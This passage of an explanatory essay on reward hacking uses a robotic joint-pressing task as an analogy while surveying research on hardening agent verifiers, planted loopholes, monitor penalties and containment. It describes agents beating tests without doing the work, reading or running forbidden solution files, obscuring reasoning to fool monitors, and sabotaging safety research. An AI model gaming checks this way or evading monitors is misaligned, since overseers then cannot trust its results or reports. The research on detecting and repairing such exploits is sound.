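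It also helps to test the criterion on a joint known to be sound. If that joint fails the criterion, the robot has no legitimate way to pass. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside evaluators to confirm that each task is solvable, because agents that can't complete a task often look for workarounds.

### The hacker-fixer loop

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, first measured how many criteria for software agents can be beaten. They tested 1,968 tasks that an agent completes by typing commands into a computer. They showed three leading models only the task descriptions and told them to pass without doing the work. At least one attack succeeded on each of 323 tasks (16%). For example, the models read answers from unprotected files or replaced a program with a fake that printed the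 expected output.

In an October follow-up, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) put the figure at 409 of 1,860 tasks, or 22%. Both papers report the same 3,632 successful attacks, so the higher figure is apparently a recount, not evidence that the problem grew.

To repair the verifiers, Zhong and colleagues gave three roles to AI models:

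1. A hacker reads the verifier's code and tries up to three times to pass without doing the task. If it fails, the loop ends.
2. A fixer studies the successful attack and changes the verifier to reject it.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly. If it passes, the change stays. If it fails, the change is undone and the fixer learns what went wrong.

The loop then repeats with the repaired verifier, for up to ten rounds. Fixers working on different tasks also share repairs to the parts their verifiers have in common.

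The hacker and fixer were a fairly weak model, Gemini 3 Flash. Stronger models then attacked the finished verifiers without seeing the code. One set of tasks, KernelBench, asks for fast programs for graphics chips, and the other, Terminal Bench, covers general computer work:

| Tasks and model | Attacks that passed, before | After | Honest attempts that passed, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
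| KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0% | 98% | 0%, then 98% once corrected |
| KernelBench, Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% | 0% | 90% | 0%, then 92% once corrected |
| Terminal Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 17% | 76% | 65% |

Letting the weak hacker read the code made up for much of its weakness. KernelBench scores an agent's program by dividing the running time of a standard program by that of the agent's. A hacker with the code found that it could raise this ratio by slowing down the standard program. Attackers without the code never tried this in 49 attempts on the same task.

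### Why someone must keep doing the task honestly

The zeros in the last column of the table show what can happen without a proper solver. To save time on KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues replaced the solver with one stored solution. That solution didn't use a standard function for loading custom code, although the task instructions showed it. The fixer blocked the function along with the exploits. Because the stored solution still passed, nobody noticed that the final verifier rejected every honest attempt. Relaxing two of the defences afterwards restored the honest pass rate to 98% and 92%, and attacks still failed.

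A verifier that rejects everything also has an attack success rate of 0%, so that figure means little without the honest pass rate. On Terminal Bench, where a model did play the solver, the hardened verifiers still rejected honest work more often. In one task, a new check compared the agent's calculation with a reference and so failed agents that had solved the problem by a slightly different method.

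Zeng and colleagues strengthened the third role. Every repaired verifier had to pass a review, accept a stored set of honest solutions, and then accept a new solution from a solver that hadn't seen the others. On 102 Terminal Bench tasks, the honest pass rate of Claude Opus 5 fell from 93% to 91% with these three safeguards, and to 71% without them. In one case, a repaired verifier accepted all 11 stored solutions but rejected a new one, because the verifier no longer received a file that the new solution needed.

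Repairs written by models also need checking because they are often wrong. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had a model write extra tests for programming tasks, then ran each test on a solution known to be correct. Of the tests that gave a clear result, 62% rejected the correct solution. Another model judged that seven of eight exploitable tasks had been repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. For the joint, this means running any new leak test on both sound and folded joints before trusting it.

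### What the remaining 17% means

On Terminal Bench, 17% of attacks passed the verifiers, all of them on 30% of the tasks. Each task faced three attacks, so about 55% of the attacks on those weaker tasks passed. About a tenth of the passing attacks were honest solutions. A policy trained on the weaker tasks would soon learn that cheating is rewarded.

The zero exploit rate on KernelBench also has limits. None of the 49 attacks succeeded, which by the arithmetic of zero-defect sampling rules out success rates above about 6% for that attacker, but is weaker evidence about a better one. Rajan found wrong solutions that passed on 22% of 49 programming tasks with an older model as attacker, and on 58% with a newer one. An exploit rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the criterion, so reports of exploit rates should name the attacker.

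Zeng and colleagues found the same when they varied what the attacker knew. Their improved loop cut Claude Opus 5's pass rate from 70% to 12% of attacks when it couldn't see the verifier, and from 99% to 63% when it could read the verifier's code. Repairing in rounds worked better than collecting up to 15 attacks and making a single repair, which left the pass rate with code access at 73% to 83%. A repair often opens a new way to cheat, which only a new attack will find.

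Manual repair hasn't solved the problem either. Engineers spent 404 hours repairing or removing tasks in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro, and Rajan's attacker still beat 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version. Some tasks can't be repaired by changing the verifier. Zhong and colleagues mention one in which the agent must overwrite a file several times before deleting it. Inside the test environment, secure erasure and ordinary deletion leave the same result, so the check would have to cover the process, as with welds.

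Rajan also tested graders without an attacker, by spoiling correct scientific results in known ways, such as scaling the numbers or shuffling the rows. Of 40 graders, five accepted clearly wrong results, including one that accepted a map with every value 34% too high. The attackers had beaten none of these five. Spoiled results reveal tolerances that are too wide, which attackers can miss because they look for shortcuts. An engineer can check a leak test in the same way, by nicking the seal of a sound joint a little more each time until the joint fails the test.

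### Planted loopholes

The audits told models to cheat, so they measure how easily a criterion can be beaten. They don't show how often agents cheat when nobody asks them to. To measure that, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, added a folder containing the solution and the tests to each of 89 tasks. A note in the folder explained that the files were there to validate the tasks. A program recorded every time an agent opened one. The agents worked under five sets of instructions, from no warning to a direct ban:

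| Model | No warning | "Avoid any vulnerability" | "Avoid any leak" | "Don't open solutions or tests" | "Don't read this folder" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34% | 16% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 17% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 12% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 25% | 6% | 3% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 60% | 52% | 7% | 16% |

(The instructions are paraphrased.) Roth and colleagues consider the second column the most realistic, since a designer who knew about a leak would close it. A general warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models and failed with the fifth. For most models, the instructions worked better the more exactly they described the loophole, but an engineer can't describe a loophole that nobody has found.

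Even a direct ban left room for interpretation. A GLM-5.2 agent told not to read the folder ran the files in it, reasoning that running them might not count as reading. A supplier might make the same kind of argument about a contract. All the rates are lower bounds, because the program recorded only exploitation of the planted loophole. Agents cheated more on harder tasks, so a trial on easy tasks may underestimate cheating in real use.

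### Slow attempts and joints that can't be restored

These results come from code, where an attempt takes few resources and every attack can start from an identical copy of the computer. A physical version of the loop would have neither advantage.

A language model can reason its way to an exploit and try many commands within one attempt, whereas a pressing policy has to discover the exploit by training. Ten rounds of three attacks and one honest attempt can therefore take far more than 40 presses. One of Luo and colleagues' training runs took 5,040 attempts. At three minutes a press, a run of that length would take ten and a half days, and ten rounds with one run each would take 15 weeks. An engineer can save time by attacking the criterion by hand, folding seals or blocking the camera. Training in a simulator is also faster, but it can't discover a fold if the simulated seal doesn't bend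 the way real rubber does.

Comparing two versions of a verifier is also harder. Zhong and colleagues stored the programs from their KernelBench attacks and scored the same programs with every version. An engineer can do this with camera recordings if the repair changes only how a model judges them. But a new leak test needs actual joints, and a joint that someone has cut open can't be tested again. If the old test passed one folded seal and the new test fails another, the second seal may have been folded more.

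The engineer can deal with this by making many bad joints in the same way and choosing at random which version tests each one. About 65 bad joints per version would give an 80% chance of detecting an improvement as large as the one from 39% to 17%. The engineer should also store some joints uncut to test later repairs, though rubber that has stayed folded for a year may no longer behave like a fresh fold.

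The percentages from code are therefore weak evidence of how well a repaired robot criterion would hold. The reason for the third role should carry over, because a leak test can be made so strict that it fails every joint. The need to attack the criterion again after each repair should carry over too. Whether a robot team could find enough exploits this way at a reasonable cost is still untested.

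### Containment, then a cause

Sometimes the exploit turns up only after training has begun. Factories have a routine for a similar situation, when a customer reports a leak. The first step is containment, in which the factory stops shipping, sets aside every joint that might have the same fault, and checks the ones already delivered. It looks for the cause only after that. Replacing the leaking joints corrects the defects, but corrective action means removing their cause, such as a worn fixture, and checking later that the leaks have stopped.

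Anthropic describes taking similar steps. In February 2026, its staff noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that didn't mention one. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. The company discarded three days of training, went back to a copy of the model saved before the behaviour appeared, and changed the training tasks responsible.

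That dealt with one case, but new tasks were arriving faster than anyone could check them. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as reward hacking or broken tests, and put them back only after repair. Human reviewers still sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic thinks this work prevented worse behaviour, which is plausible, but it has no matching training run without the repairs to compare against.

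Going back to an earlier copy of the policy makes sense for the robot too. If the current policy folds every seal, it will have few sound presses to learn from when training continues with the repaired reward. A copy from before the folding began still makes some sound presses.

### Repairing the criterion or penalizing the behaviour

When a criterion is difficult to repair, an engineer might instead subtract points whenever a monitor detects cheating. The reward then depends on the monitor's output, so the policy can gain as much by evading detection as by not cheating.

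OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 on using a model to read another model's written reasoning and penalizing signs of cheating. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) summarizes their finding that such penalties can fail to stop the cheating and teach the model to obscure its reasoning. The engineer then still has the original problem and has lost one way of detecting it.

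Wong and colleagues tested penalties for cheating on a small language model that could pass programming tasks by overwriting the tests. Most runs with a simple penalty still ended in cheating, and the model learned less real programming than when it trained without the loophole. The model also learned to surround its cheating with reassuring explanations, some of which misled the monitor checking for it. An artificial monitor that made at least as many mistakes, but at random, worked better because its mistakes had no pattern for the model to exploit, as a blind spot does.

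Penalties sometimes work. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a flat penalty for detected cheating let a model's honest performance recover and keep improving. Wong and colleagues also got much better results when they made the monitor more sensitive, made the tasks easier, and either used a stronger monitor or dropped suspicious attempts from training instead of penalizing them. But they found no method that stopped all cheating without reducing performance somewhat, and they say monitoring can't replace careful task design. If a monitor could recognize every cheat, its verdict could become part of the criterion, so penalties are most useful for flaws that nobody knows how to repair.

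For language models, there is another reason to remove the flaw early. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in other settings, for example by sabotaging safety research. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the main effect with a different model. Misbehaviour in unrelated tests rose as the model learned to cheat, but not when it trained on a repaired version of the same tasks.

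Jose and Stastny also tried telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour didn't follow. Another team repeated the experiment and saw no such benefit. Training the model beforehand on documents that presented cheating as acceptable made things worse, even though the model then expressed that view when asked. Repairing the criterion is safer than either approach because it removes the reward for cheating.

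The wider effects can be hard to notice. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues deliberately trained a large model on 80 Anthropic tasks that were open to cheating. In simulations, the trained model attacked other companies' computers to steal an answer key, which the original model never did. Yet it seemed well behaved in tests without an obvious grader. A policy that only presses shafts has no wider behaviour of this kind for training to corrupt, so this evidence matters mainly for language models and robots built on them.

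Models may also keep behaviors from earlier training after the tasks are repaired. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) removed the leaked answers from a set of programming tasks, and nearly every model tested still searched for them.

### Freezing the criterion and using fresh cases

A criterion that changes during training makes the results hard to interpret. If the success rate rises from 80% to 90% while someone widens the depth tolerance, nobody can tell whether the robot improved. People are also more likely to find a requirement unreasonable after their robot has failed it.

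*Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) proposes fixing the acceptance conditions before anyone optimizes an agent. A justified change would create a new version of the criterion, and results under each version would be kept separate. The paper doesn't measure whether this improves the agents that people accept, so the case for it rests on reasoning and on similar practice in industry.

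Engineers can still repair a frozen criterion, but only between training runs. Suppose 96% of the robot's presses pass under version 1, which has no leak test. Version 2 adds one, and 88% of the retrained robot's presses pass. If only 71% of the old policy's presses pass under version 2, the robot has improved by 17 percentage points, even though its reported pass rate fell. To make this comparison, the engineer has to keep the old policy or enough of the joints it made. If an exploit appears during a run, the engineer should stop the run instead of quietly changing the reward.

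Joints used to repair a criterion can't also be used to measure how good it is, for the same reason that the best of 100 policies needs testing again. Suppose an engineer tries 20 versions of the leak test on the same 30 folded seals, and each version actually misses 10% of folds. There is a 58% chance that at least one version detects all 30. On 30 new folds, that version has only a 4% chance of another perfect result. Zhong and colleagues applied the same principle when they tested their repaired verifiers against attackers they had not used in the repairs.

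For the robot, the fresh set should contain bad joints made by people who haven't seen the repaired test, and sound joints pressed in ways that the repair team didn't use. If the criterion fails on this set and the engineer repairs it again, those joints become part of the old set, and the next version needs another fresh set.
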